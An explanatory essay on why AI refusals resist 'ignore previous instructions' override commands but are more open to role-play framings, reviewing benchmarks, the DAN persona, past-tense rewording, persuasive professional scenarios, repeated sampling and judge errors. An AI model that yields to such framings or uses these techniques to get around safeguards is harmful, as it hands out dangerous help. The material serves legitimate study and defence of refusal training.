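# Why safety refusals may resist "ignore previous instructions" attacks while remaining open to role-play framings

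## What refusals, override commands and role-play framings are

Companies that release chat models train most of them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give the harmful help. A user can make such a request plainly, put an override command before it, or place a role-play framing around it. An override command is an explicit instruction to disregard earlier instructions, rules or ethical limits. A role-play framing leaves the request unchanged but sets it within a persona, a story or a professional scenario. Models tend to refuse both the plain request and the one preceded by an override command, but they sometimes give the help when the same request appears inside a role-play.

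This seems odd, because developers build these systems to follow instructions. An override command explicitly tells the model to disregard whatever is blocking the request, while a role-play framing may never mention it, so one would expect the override command to be more likely to work. Measurements are needed to show how large the difference still is on current models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attacks of this sort have generally become harder, though users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing.

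Override commands and role-play framings are both attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt written to get help that the model would refuse if the user asked plainly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term similarly, as a prompt from the system's main user that aims to get around restrictions on the output. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, has a wider definition that includes tampering with the model itself, which is not relevant to how a prompt's wording affects refusals.

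### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After a poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that a similar prediction would be a little better. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples.

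Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the internet. It also learns a good deal about malicious software. Developers filter some harmful material out of the data before training, but a model that can write and repair ordinary code already has much of the ability needed to write malicious code.

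Next, developers tune the base model to follow instructions. NIST describes the steps using InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In supervised fine-tuning, people write a fairly small set of ideal assistant replies, and the network trains on them by the same next-token method. People then compare alternative replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

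Refusal training uses the same tools for a narrower purpose. Developers add examples of a model refusing harmful requests, or they reward such refusals and penalise harmful answers. This requires deciding which requests the model should refuse. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI has since revised the document.

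A refusal is a learned response, and the training that produces it doesn't erase what the model learned in pre-training. A model that declines to write malicious software usually still knows how to write it, and NIST warns that attackers can target the tuning to recover abilities it was meant to curb. Many companies also run separate filters that block harmful messages before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. From outside, a filter's block can look like a model's refusal, so someone testing a product may draw the wrong conclusions about the model's training.

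### What the model receives

A conversation contains text from several parties. The application's developer usually writes a system prompt, which describes the model's job (e.g. "You are a helpful financial assistant") and which the user may never see. The user's messages and the model's replies follow. The conversation may also include text from third parties, when the application fetches a web page or a document and pastes it in.

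All of this reaches the network as a single sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each party's text begins. NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Developers try to compensate by training models on an order of authority, such as the ranking of instructions by source in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But models still cannot dependably tell their own privileged text from a user's, according to the programmer Simon Willison's account of 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

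As the network processes a sequence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Because activations change with each input while the weights stay fixed after training, researchers can examine activations to see how a model has represented a particular prompt. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. An activation direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as the model's tendency to refuse.

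A simple way to look for one is to run many harmful requests and many harmless ones through the model, average the activations at a chosen layer for each group, and subtract:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

For a new prompt with activation *a*, *a*·*d* / |*d*| measures how far the prompt falls along the direction *d*. A high value means only that the prompt resembles the harmful group in this respect. To test whether the network uses the direction, researchers shift the activations along it and check whether the replies change. This distinction matters for role-play because a direction that tracks harm may not drive refusal.

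### Two uses of "ignore previous instructions"

The phrase "ignore previous instructions" became famous for diverting a model from its assigned task, not for defeating refusals. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described some examples by Riley Goodside. In one, a prompt instructed GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate an English text into French. The text was itself an order to ignore the translation task and print a joke instead, and GPT-3 printed the joke.

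Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks on GPT-3 systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They looked at goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the developer's task with another, and prompt leaking, where the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's prompt. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the attacker put the command in the slot that the developer's prompt reserved for the user's input. The command therefore cancelled a sentence a line or two above it in the same prompt. The attack did not require the new task to be harmful or the old one to be a safety rule.

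Willison named this prompt injection, after an older attack on databases, and has since complained about people who stretch the term. Willison (2024) stated that prompt injection and jailbreaking are different. In his definitions, reproduced in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety measures inside the model.

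The puzzle about role-play concerns only jailbreaking. When a user tells a chat model to drop its ethical limits, the conversation may contain no written statement of those limits for the command to cancel. Refusal training stored them in the weights, as a tendency spread across many parameters. The command only adds more text, and the model responds to it as its training has shaped it to. The success of commands like Perez and Ribeiro's is therefore poor evidence for either the strength or the weakness of refusals.

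Real products blur this distinction somewhat. NIST counts both system prompts and reinforcement learning among the restrictions developers use, and a product may well have both a written rule against a topic and a trained reluctance to discuss it. An override command could then cancel the written rule but leave the trained reluctance in place. The results of an override test are therefore easier to interpret if the reader knows what the system prompt contained.

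The vocabulary is also inconsistent. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines jailbreaking as disguising a malicious prompt as a benign one, and prompt injection as disguising user text as system instructions. A plain order to abandon one's ethics disguises nothing, so it fits neither definition well. MITRE lists instruction override as one of several jailbreak strategies, and that classification makes sense here.

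Override commands and role-play framings are both only text, and neither changes the model's weights. An override command has no refusal instruction to cancel, but the same is true of a role-play framing, so this can't explain why only the override command would fail. If models respond differently to the two, the reason has to lie in how training shaped their response to each kind of text.

### The parts of a role-play framing

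"Role-play" covers several things that writers often group together but that are useful to distinguish. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), for instance, groups roles, personas and "operational modes" as one family of attack, impersonation.

The persona is the speaker the model is asked to play, such as a fictional character or a member of some profession. The scenario is the situation in which the harmful material would belong, such as a scene in a novel or a training exercise at work. A prompt can have either without the other. For example, a novelist may ask for a scene without asking the model to play anyone, and a user may assign a character with no plot.

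Many role-play prompts also include instructions on how to answer, such as to stay in character, leave out warnings or use a certain format. These instructions have little to do with pretending and could also accompany a plain request. MITRE lists persona switching, fictional settings and output format constraints as separate strategies, and NIST likewise separates role-play from instructions that forbid a refusal or dictate the style of the reply.

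Separating the parts of a role-play prompt matters for experiments. Suppose a tester finds that a prompt with a persona, a scenario and a ban on warnings draws more harmful answers than a plain request. The increase may come from the pretence or from the ban on warnings. Each of the three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of the prompt, and only comparing them could show which part is responsible.

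Role-play jailbreaks can combine several elements, as the best-known example shows. In December 2022 a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to speak as "DAN", short for "do anything now", a persona supposedly free of the usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, and that ChatGPT would decline certain questions even while speaking as DAN. Users reworded the prompt and numbered the new versions. By early 2023 merely asking the model to pretend was no longer enough, and version 5.0 added a game with penalties for breaking character. Users suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps, but the company declined to comment, so outsiders could not tell whether new training or a new filter was responsible.

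DAN has always combined role-play with something close to an override command, because its character is defined by being exempt from the rules. Later variants added an explicit override command to the persona, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* when they sorted jailbreak prompts shared online. A model that refuses DAN today may therefore be reacting to the announced exemption and not to the persona. A framing that doesn't mention rules would be a cleaner test of role-play.

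The episode also shows the difference between two kinds of attack. A fixed template is wording that people reuse unchanged for many requests, so a developer who has seen it can train a model to resist it. Adaptive rewriting means rewording the request in response to each refusal. Reddit users did this by hand, while researchers now often use another model to do it.

### What an attack success rate measures

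Most of the evidence on these questions comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw an answer judged harmful under a stated rule:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful / all attempts

The measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. For example, 100 attempts might produce 50 refusals, 25 vague remarks on the topic, 15 sets of specific but wrong instructions, and 10 sets of instructions that would work. The success rate is 50 per cent if anything short of a refusal counts, 25 per cent if the answer must be specific, and 10 per cent if it must be usable. Role-play results are especially sensitive to this choice, because a character can boast at length about being wicked without conveying anything useful, and a lenient judge will score that as a success.

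A jailbreak's success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for the plain request, so that the jailbreak isn't credited with answers the model would have given anyway. Shen and colleagues tested every question with and without jailbreaks, and counted a reply only if it actually answered the question. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 they tested answered 41 per cent of the plain questions, partly because the list included topics such as legal and financial advice, which the model tended not to refuse.

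The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. If a single attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A study that tries one wording of an override command and ten versions of a role-play framing could therefore report 5 per cent for the override and 40 per cent for the role-play, even if the two were equally effective per attempt.

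## Whether current measurements show the difference

In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, released results that come close to a direct comparison. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 264 plainly worded harmful requests and versions of them using known jailbreak techniques. The plain requests included 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime, hate and breaches of privacy. The team took twelve techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one out of the results because of a limitation in the automated judge. Every test consisted of one message and one reply, so no attack could be adjusted after the tested model refused.

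The judge gave each reply a score from 0 to 2 for how far the reply treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and another from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it gave. For nine of the eleven kinds of harm, a reply counted as unsafe if either score was 2. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the practical help score counted.

Overall, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent on the plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap varied by subject. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies 1.56 per cent of the time (three of 192), and the attacks raised this to 16.67 per cent. For sexual content, the rate fell under attack, from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent. A jailbreak can only add unsafe replies where the model would otherwise have given a safe one, so the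 subjects that models refuse most reliably have the most room for an increase.

### Override commands and role-play in the MLCommons results

The results by technique match the pattern the puzzle assumes. Role-play and templates, which MLCommons counts as one category, had the highest average rate of unsafe replies, at 35.7 per cent. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a rigid format such as structured data, came next at 32.8 per cent. Maple and colleagues report that override commands, a separate category called "direct override patterns", fell between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent, as did encoding tricks and small changes to spelling or wording. The rate for plain requests was 11.08 per cent, so override commands added between 0.9 and 3.8 percentage points, while role-play and templates added 24.6.

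This is a large difference, but it depends on what MLCommons put into each category. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sorting rules. It assigns each attack to exactly one category, according to the main way the attack manipulates the model, and it separates direct overrides from role-play or template framing. Elsewhere, though, it groups together commands to ignore instructions, unrestricted personas and templates with many rules. Many real prompts, such as DAN, combine these, so a sorter has to decide which part matters more. The role-play category may therefore contain prompts that include an override command. It also covers templates, which may involve little pretence.

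Prompts that rely mainly on an override command probably don't contain much of a story, so their low success rate is fairly good evidence that the command does little by itself. The high success rate for role-play is harder to interpret, because it could result from the persona, the rest of the template or the combination.

Some of what counts as role-play in the broad sense is also missing. The team left out the only technique in the category "content framing and deception". The sorting rules separate harmless-looking context and scenarios from personas, so professional scenarios probably belong in that missing category. If so, little can be inferred from the 35.7 per cent about requests that pose as ordinary work.

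For each technique, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development requests, using three models, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. The published rates therefore show what each technique can do after some tuning, and a typical user's first attempt would probably do worse. The tuning may also have favoured role-play, because a role-play template has more parts to vary than an order to ignore the rules. The best of twenty variants will usually beat the best of two, even if the variants are equally good on average. MLCommons withholds the details of its attacks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many settings the team tried for each technique.

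It also withholds which requests went with which attack. All the attack prompts derive from the same pool of 264 requests, but without those pairings, nobody outside the project can compare how a given model responded to the same request after an override command and inside a role-play.

### Which models account for the increase

The average resilience gap across the eight models hides a difference by size. The three smaller models, from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba, had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally towards the overall gap of 7.57 points, the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of those five (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than on the plain requests.

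A model can score better under attack because it fails to follow the altered request and so produces something harmless, because the judge misreads an unusual reply, or because the model recognises signs of an attack and refuses. Maple and colleagues could not distinguish these causes. They also don't publish results for each technique on each model, and their published averages don't show whether the gap between role-play and override commands exists on all eight models or comes largely from the three small ones.

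The judge made many mistakes too. Against labels that people had given, it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If *u* is the true share of unsafe replies, the judge would report

measured rate = 0.836*u* + 0.379(1 − *u*)

which is at least 37.9 per cent whatever *u* is. Every average that MLCommons reports is lower than that. The benchmark must therefore contain many replies that are easier to judge than the labelled ones, probably because they are clear refusals. The errors may then be concentrated among the replies that aren't clear refusals, and role-play seems to produce more of those. Some of the 24.6 extra points for role-play could be false alarms, though the published figures give no way to estimate how many.

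### How the judge changes the ranking

Another study from October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, shows how much a ranking of attacks can depend on the judge. The researchers ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. The simplest counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The second used a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. The third used a larger language model to check whether the reply refused and to rate how specific and convincing it was.

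Three of the eight attacks show the problem. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive reframing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English, which contain no refusal phrase but give no help either.

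The science-fiction template, a kind of role-play framing, had a success rate between zero and two thirds, depending on the judge. Someone who used only the classifier, which gave the zero, would conclude that fiction never works on these models. The template scored slightly higher than persuasion when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 15 points lower when a language model graded the replies. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual replies, so they can't tell which judge was right.

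The comparison was uneven because persuasion had five attempts at each request and the template had one. In a follow-up on Vicuna, the researchers compared the template with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. Rewording was 32 points ahead under the original settings. When they limited each attack to at most five candidate replies, which meant cutting rewording from five separate searches to one, the template was 50 points ahead.

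Repeating a request can also get past a refusal, even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 gave no successful answers to the 50 plain requests when the researchers asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, the language-model judge found at least one successful answer for half of them. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

### A comparison with human attackers

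The MLCommons team used prepared techniques, whereas Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English, by hand in two-hour sessions. The researchers collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and labelled each with the techniques it contained. The students succeeded in 185 conversations.

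Conversations that used impersonation or fiction succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time (105 of 696). Privilege escalation, where the user claims special authority over the model or tells it that it is already free of its limits, succeeded 11.0 per cent of the time (11 of 100). Students who asked plainly succeeded 6.4 per cent of the time (7 of 110).

The researchers classed override commands, which tell the model to disregard earlier rules, as "goal conflict" rather than "privilege escalation", though the latter sounds like the natural counterpart to role-play. Goal-conflict attacks succeeded 11.9 per cent of the time, but they also include quite different techniques. One of these, supplying the opening words of the model's reply, succeeded in 31.1 per cent of the conversations where students combined it with other techniques, so the rate for override commands alone may well be lower than 11.9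 per cent.

The difference is in the same direction as the MLCommons result, but the evidence is weak. With only 100 conversations in the privilege escalation group, chance could easily produce a difference of four points. Most conversations had several labels, so the groups overlap heavily, and many successes must count for both role-play and another label. The students also chose their own techniques, so they may have used role-play on easier tasks. Some of those tasks involved a written rule in the system prompt, such as an instruction to keep a word secret, which gives an override command something to cancel.

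DAN-style prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations in this test (31.8 per cent). The DAN template had been public since late 2022, but evidently it could still work in 2025 on a small model from a university group. Results on models from the largest developers look very different.

### Three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten broad categories. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks that needed new wording. When an automated scorer flagged a reply as harmful, five judge models, each from a different company, reviewed it. Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed that the reply was harmful.

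The study covers four kinds of attack. Fixed templates apply the same change to every request. Persuasive reframing rewrites the request once, without feedback from the target, using devices such as appeals to authority, hypotheticals and role-play. In a refinement loop, the attacking model uses each refusal to revise the request. Tree search does the same along several branches and drops the unpromising ones.

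| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasive reframing, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Refinement loop | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Role-play appears on both sides of this table. One of the six types of fixed template was a DAN-style persona. The others were encodings, ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, a set of prior examples and an encyclopaedia format. Franco reports only combined results for the six, but these still give an upper limit on DAN's success rate. Each type had 7,826 attempts, and all six together produced 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Even if every success had come from DAN, its rate would have been about 1.0 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent on Fable 5.

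Persuasive reframing, which worked much better on two of the three models, also used role-play, but Franco gives no separate figure for it there. The subjects on which Fable 5.1 did worst are still suggestive. Across persuasion and tree search, it gave harmful answers to 45.6 per cent of attempts about psychological manipulation and 31.7 per cent of those about white-collar crime. Franco links these results to plausible professional framings, such as a researcher who studies coercion or a compliance team that models fraud. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical subjects such as ransomware, where the two Fable models resisted almost all attempts.

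None of the attacks in the study was an override command, so the results can't show whether the gap that MLCommons found on open-weight models also exists on these three models.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Persuasive reframing succeeded about eighteen times as often on the newer Fable model as on the older one, and a single attempt was nearly as effective as a whole tree search. If the result holds, resistance to this kind of framing can get much worse from one version to the next, even when the developer is presumably trying to improve it.

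But the attacker also changed. Franco used one version of Alibaba's Qwen model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one against Fable 5.1 some months later. A better attacker would make the target look weaker. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, because a better attacker should have helped every kind of attack about equally, whereas tree search improved far less than persuasion. On child safety, the success rate of tree search even fell, from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent.

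This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The newer Qwen model might be better at persuasion in particular, and tree search also used a different scorer in the later round. Franco has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the matter. He considers the direction of the change reliable but its exact size uncertain.

Unanswered prompts also complicate the comparison, because an empty reply can never count as harmful and a model that often returns nothing will look robust. Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91.0 per cent of the attempts, Fable 5.1 for 76.4 per cent and Fable 5 for 56.1 per cent. Most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search disappears when only the attempts that got a reply are counted. Among those, tree search succeeded 10.1 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7 per cent on Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent on Fable 5.1.

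Fable 5 keeps its advantage on persuasion when only answered prompts are counted, with a rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 9.5 per cent for Fable 5.1. It therefore seems to have handled one-off reframings better even when it engaged with them. However, the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most dangerous ones, so the remaining prompts may not be comparable across models.

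The judging rule affects the models' ranking here too. If one vote out of five is enough for a success, Opus 4.8 is the weakest model, at 10.4 per cent across persuasion and tree search, and Fable 5.1 is at 9.9 per cent. Under Franco's four-vote rule, Fable 5.1 is the weakest at 8.2 per cent, and Opus 4.8 falls to 5.8 per cent. Fable 5 does best under every rule.

Franco also read a sample of the persuasion successes on Fable 5.1. In about a fifth of them, the model first refused or took an educational tone, then supplied the harmful material. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would probably miss many of these successes. In the translation example, such a judge made the opposite error, counting useless replies as successes.

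Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Franco did not test.

### Fixed wording against fresh wording

A sceptic could take Franco's results as a sign that the puzzle about role-play is badly posed, because role-play has no special power and what matters is whether an attack's wording is fixed or new. On this view, training against known jailbreaks works on both famous personas and famous override commands, which is why DAN now fails on the leading models. Role-play seems to survive only because people can keep writing new stories, whereas there are so few ways to tell a model to ignore its rules that each new override command is nearly a copy of an old one.

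The history fits this well. In May 2025 Pathade reported a success rate of 89.6 per cent for role-play, far above anything in the 2026 results for current models. The models, requests and judges all differ, so the two figures don't measure a decline. But DAN, which once worked on ChatGPT, almost never works on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, even though it is a role-play prompt.

Franco's comparison of fixed and fresh attacks doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the attacks also differ in kind. Most of the fixed templates were encodings and similar tricks, while the fresh attacks reframed the request. It would be fairer to compare DAN with fresh one-off framings. On Opus 4.8, the fresh framings succeeded nearly three times as often as DAN (235 times against 80), even with the most generous assumption about DAN. On Fable 5, the same assumption gives 17 successes against 33 out of 7,826, a small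 difference in absolute terms.

Fable 5 also poses a problem for the sceptic, because the persuasive reframings were new to it but succeeded only 0.42 per cent of the time. Attacks that adapted to its refusals did considerably better, so new wording and feedback should be treated as separate advantages. Feedback worked quickly, with the first step of the tree search producing about half of the search's initial successes on both Fable models.

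The MLCommons results are also hard to explain by novelty alone. All the techniques tested were already known, and none could adapt to the model under test. Role-play and templates still drew unsafe replies more than twice as often as override commands, though they should have failed at similar rates if publication were what makes attacks fail. The sceptic can answer that the smaller models may have had less training against known templates, or that some techniques used another model to write new prompts. MLCommons has not published enough detail to rule out either answer.

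The evidence from older and smaller models is mixed. DAN's success on Minerva is compatible with the sceptical view if that model had little training against DAN. The follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues fits that view less well, because a fixed fictional template beat fresh rewording by 50 points on Vicuna when both had the same limit on replies. But Vicuna is an old model with weak refusals and may never have learned to resist that template.

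In covert tests in 2026, testers from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) triggered safeguards at first and then got around them, which shows that a first refusal may not be final. The GAO's summary doesn't name the techniques, so the tests aren't evidence about role-play in particular.

None of these studies reports success rates for the same requests sent to the same model both behind an override command and inside a role-play. MLCommons comes closest, but it averages results over eight models and puts role-play and templates in one category. To test the sceptical view, researchers would need four versions of each request: an old override command, a newly worded one, an old role-play and a newly written one. Each would need the same number of attempts and the same judge. The new override command should succeed about as often as the new role-play if the sceptic is right, and less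 often if role-play has an advantage of its own. These studies offer the least evidence on newly worded override commands, since Franco tested none and MLCommons doesn't disclose how its own were worded.

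## The view that refusal training covers only phrasings like those it has seen

A language model learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples than the large, varied body of text it learns to write from. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that pre-training therefore gives a model many abilities that its refusal examples don't cover, such as reading an unusual format. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand and answer it, but its refusal training hasn't prepared it to decline. They called this mismatched generalisation and proposed it alongside another cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions and training to refuse favour different answers.

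On this view, an override command looks much like the examples in a model's refusal training, while a new story or professional scenario often doesn't.

### Tests on the models of 2023

Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and tried about 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then leading models. They labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered only one of the 32 plain requests and Claude answered none. Each of these two models gave a harmful answer to every request under at least one method. This measure is generous to the attacks, since each request had 28 chances to succeed.

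The results for encoded text are more informative about the cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read requests in a common text encoding, and gave harmful answers to 3 per cent of them. GPT-4 could read them, and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent. The weakness appeared with the ability, as one would expect if abilities generalise to more kinds of input than refusals do. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem, because each new ability would also need safety training.

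Their role-play results are less consistent. Three popular role-play prompts drew harmful answers from GPT-4 for between 50 and 75 per cent of the requests. On Claude v1.3, two of the three failed completely and the other succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role-play, so refusal training could cover role-play as early as 2023. But the training was too broad, because Claude refused even a harmless request when they put it inside these prompts. It also left Claude open to encodings and other methods.

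All this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders couldn't inspect either company's training data to check whether the forms that worked were missing from it. Wei and colleagues also explained DAN by competing objectives, not mismatched generalisation, so anyone who uses mismatched generalisation to explain role-play is going further than they did.

### How training on one prompt affects another

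Research on learning dynamics, which examines how training on one example changes a network's output on another, suggests a mechanism. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a result by Ren and Sutherland to study over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For a small training step, the result is approximately

Δ log π(*y* | *x′*) ≈ −η · *A*(*x′*) · *K*(*x′*, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

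Here *x* is the training prompt, *y* is the answer the example teaches, and *x′* is another prompt. The left side is the change in the log probability that the model answers *x′* with *y*. On the right, *G* describes how the training example pushes the model's output, η is the step size, and *A* converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log probability. *K* determines how much of the push on *x* carries over to *x′*.

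*K* is the dot product of two lists of numbers, which give how much a small change in each weight would alter the output for *x* and for *x′*. It is large when the same weights affect both prompts in the same way. *K* measures similarity inside the network, which can differ from how similar the prompts look to a reader.

When *y* is a refusal, Lu and colleagues simplify this to a rough rule:

change in the chance of refusing *x′* ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

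They tested the idea by training three small open-weight models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *K* between the harmful prompts and these harmless ones was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the same theory, reports similar stability.

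Lu and colleagues then added a training stage before the refusal examples to teach the network to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. This lowered *K* between them, and refusals spread less. On one set of harmless but alarming prompts, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34 to 71 per cent, while its safety score on harmful prompts fell from 95 to 94 per cent. This is better evidence than the original correlation because they changed *K* and the spread of refusals changed with it.

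An example with invented numbers shows how the rule could apply to the puzzle. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 harmful requests that follow well-known override commands, each paired with a refusal. Each example raises the chance of refusal by half a percentage point for a prompt with a similarity of 1, and by proportionately less for other prompts. Two new prompts both start with a 50 per cent chance of refusal. One uses a reworded override command, with an average similarity of 0.8 to the training examples, and the other uses a new story, with an average similarity of 0.1. After training, the chances of refusal are:

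- reworded override command: 50 + (100 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 90 per cent
- new story: 50 + (100 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 55 per cent

If the developer adds 100 assorted stories with an average similarity of 0.2 to the new story, the chance that the model refuses the new story rises by another 10 points, to 65 per cent. If all 100 were close variants of the new story, with a similarity of 0.8, the chance would rise by 40 points instead. This would explain how a developer can block a fixed template like DAN without doing much to stop role-play attacks in general.

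The rule holds only for small steps, and Lu and colleagues applied it only to the first token of a reply, reasoning that this token largely decides whether the model refuses. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) also found tasks where fine-tuning did not follow this kind of mathematics. The most important limit is that Lu and colleagues studied over-refusal and measured no role-play prompts, so extending their result to role-play is an inference.

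### Few commands, many stories

The inference is plausible for override commands. Most of them are near-copies of published ones, so training on a modest number of refusals could cover most of the commands a user is likely to try.

Stories and professional scenarios vary far more, and most of the possible ones have never appeared in anyone's refusal data. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including role-play and narrative framings, and calculated that these could form more than 100 million distinct prompts. They also adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of widely shared ones.

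But this view doesn't easily explain why role-play framings work, since the prompt still contains every word of the harmful request that a refusal example might have taught the model to react to. Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread to harmless prompts that sound harmful. If a shared word like "kill" can make a model refuse a question about computers, it's odd that the model wouldn't refuse a prompt that contains the whole harmful request.

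A defender of the view can reply that *K* depends on the entire prompt. A long story might affect so many other weights that the request inside it contributes little to *K*. That may be true, but researchers would need to measure it. They could use an open-weight model to compute *K* between plain harmful requests and the same requests inside role-plays, then compare it with *K* for override commands. If the role-plays were as similar to the plain requests as the override commands are, that would seriously weaken this explanation. Without such a measurement, the argument risks becoming circular, with a framing counted as unlike the training data simply because it worked.

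### Refusals that fail after a change of form

Several studies have found that refusals can fail when a request changes form but keeps roughly the same meaning. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a change of tense alone. A model reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. The attack success rate on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 1 to 88 per cent under one judge and from 1 to 65 per cent under a stricter one. Under the more lenient judge, a single attempt was enough for 57 per cent of the requests.

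However, past-tense wording can change a request's meaning as well as its form, because a question about what people once did can be a question about history. The future tense also worked, but less well (61 per cent on GPT-4o, and only 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53 per cent). Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible explanations, of which only the first concerns coverage: refusal data may contain more requests about the future, or models may treat questions about the past as more benign.

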